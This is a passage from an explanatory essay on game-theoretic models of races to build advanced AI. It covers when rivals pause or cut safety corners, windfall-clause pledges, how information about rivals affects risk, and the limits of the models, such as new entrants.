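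If both rivals think a catastrophe would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they fear it less than they fear losing, both race. They are most likely to race when they are nearly level. In mixed cases, both may prefer a joint pause but worry that the other will cheat, or the leader may pause while the follower sees a chance to overtake it.

Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more situations. Cutting corners is most tempting when countries are confident they know what success requires, because a small gain in speed can then decide the race. The same shortcut improves the odds less when luck plays a larger part. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams take more care if differences in capability are usually large compared with what they could gain by skipping precautions.

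Monitoring a rival cannot resolve uncertainty about whether superintelligence is feasible, because the rival doesn't know either. But if one country shows that it is feasible, a rival that had paused because success seemed doubtful may start to race, much as a follower in Choi's model may speed up after learning that a problem is solvable.

### When more information helps

The clearest test of whether information is good or bad adds one option to Armstrong and colleagues' model. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), companies can sign a binding pledge to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The pledge shrinks the winner's advantage over the loser, so both have less reason to cut corners.

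Suppose the teams from the earlier example, with capabilities of 1.5 and 1.3, are companies that know each other's position. Without a pledge, the chance of disaster is 80 percent, and the expected payoff is 0.2 for the leader and 0 for the follower. Suppose also that both value money donated to the chosen causes half as much as money they keep. If they pledge to donate 89 percent of the prize, the leader can be completely safe and still win. The leader's expected payoff rises to 0.56 and the follower's to 0.44, so both would sign.

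When the companies could only choose how careful to be, knowing that the race was close made it dangerous. Once they can make a binding deal, they can use the same knowledge to see how much they would gain from one. If the capabilities were 1.5 and 0.4, the leader would refuse a deal, but with such a large lead it would have no reason to cut corners anyway. Bova and colleagues find that companies that know each other's capabilities are often willing to accept a wider range of pledges. The weak point is enforcement, because the winner might be powerful enough to ignore its promise.

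Whether information makes a race safer depends mainly on whether the players can respond to it and reach an agreement, but also on what they learn about one another. Knowing how capable a rival is encourages corner-cutting in a close race. If a company can tell whether a rival has slowed down, it can slow down in return, though Fudenberg and Koh show that this can backfire when trust is moderate.

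Outsiders currently know much more about how capable the leading companies are than about what they are doing. Public benchmarks show nearly tied companies how close they are, while their training runs and unreleased systems stay mostly secret. If these models of the race are roughly right, that is a bad combination. An evaluator with inside access, as METR has had, could in principle tell companies whether a rival was keeping to an agreed slowdown without revealing how capable its AI systems were, but the companies would first have to agree to slow down.

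### What the models leave out

All these models let players be unsure how close their rivals are, but most assume that the players know the correct odds. The researchers know how often their rivals have breakthroughs, and the students knew the number of periods over which the messages would arrive. American governments in the 1940s and 1950s did not know the odds, and they badly misjudged both German and Soviet progress. A company that overestimates its rivals' speed will move too early even if it follows the model's best strategy exactly.

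The models also leave out most of what happens inside a company or government. They treat each player as a single decision-maker with fixed goals, while a real company has investors, managers and safety staff who may disagree about whether to slow down. The Berkeley students were playing for about $15 each and faced no risk of disaster. Their behavior supports the general idea that people wait longer when they can't tell when others will move, but it is weak evidence of what people would do if a mistake could be fatal.

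The most important omission from these models is new rivals. They fix the number of players from the start, at two in Fudenberg and Koh's papers and in those about countries, and at three in Gan's main example. Even when a researcher doesn't know whether anyone else has had a breakthrough, they know how many others are trying. Nobody can enter halfway through, as DeepSeek and Moonshot seemed to do to people who had been watching only the famous companies.

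An outsider could undo a slowdown that both leaders were keeping to. Suppose the two leaders agree to advance at half speed while a third company, six months behind, continues at full speed. The third company would draw level after a year. Even if the leaders could see everything each other was doing and trusted each other completely, they would still have to choose between speeding up and being overtaken. If they expected this from the beginning, they would have less reason to slow down.

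Bringing the third company into the agreement would solve the problem only until a fourth came close. The leaders could gain time by limiting what outsiders can copy or buy. Gan's remedy of publishing every finding would end the race among those who share, but it would leave them less time because outsiders could use the findings to catch up.
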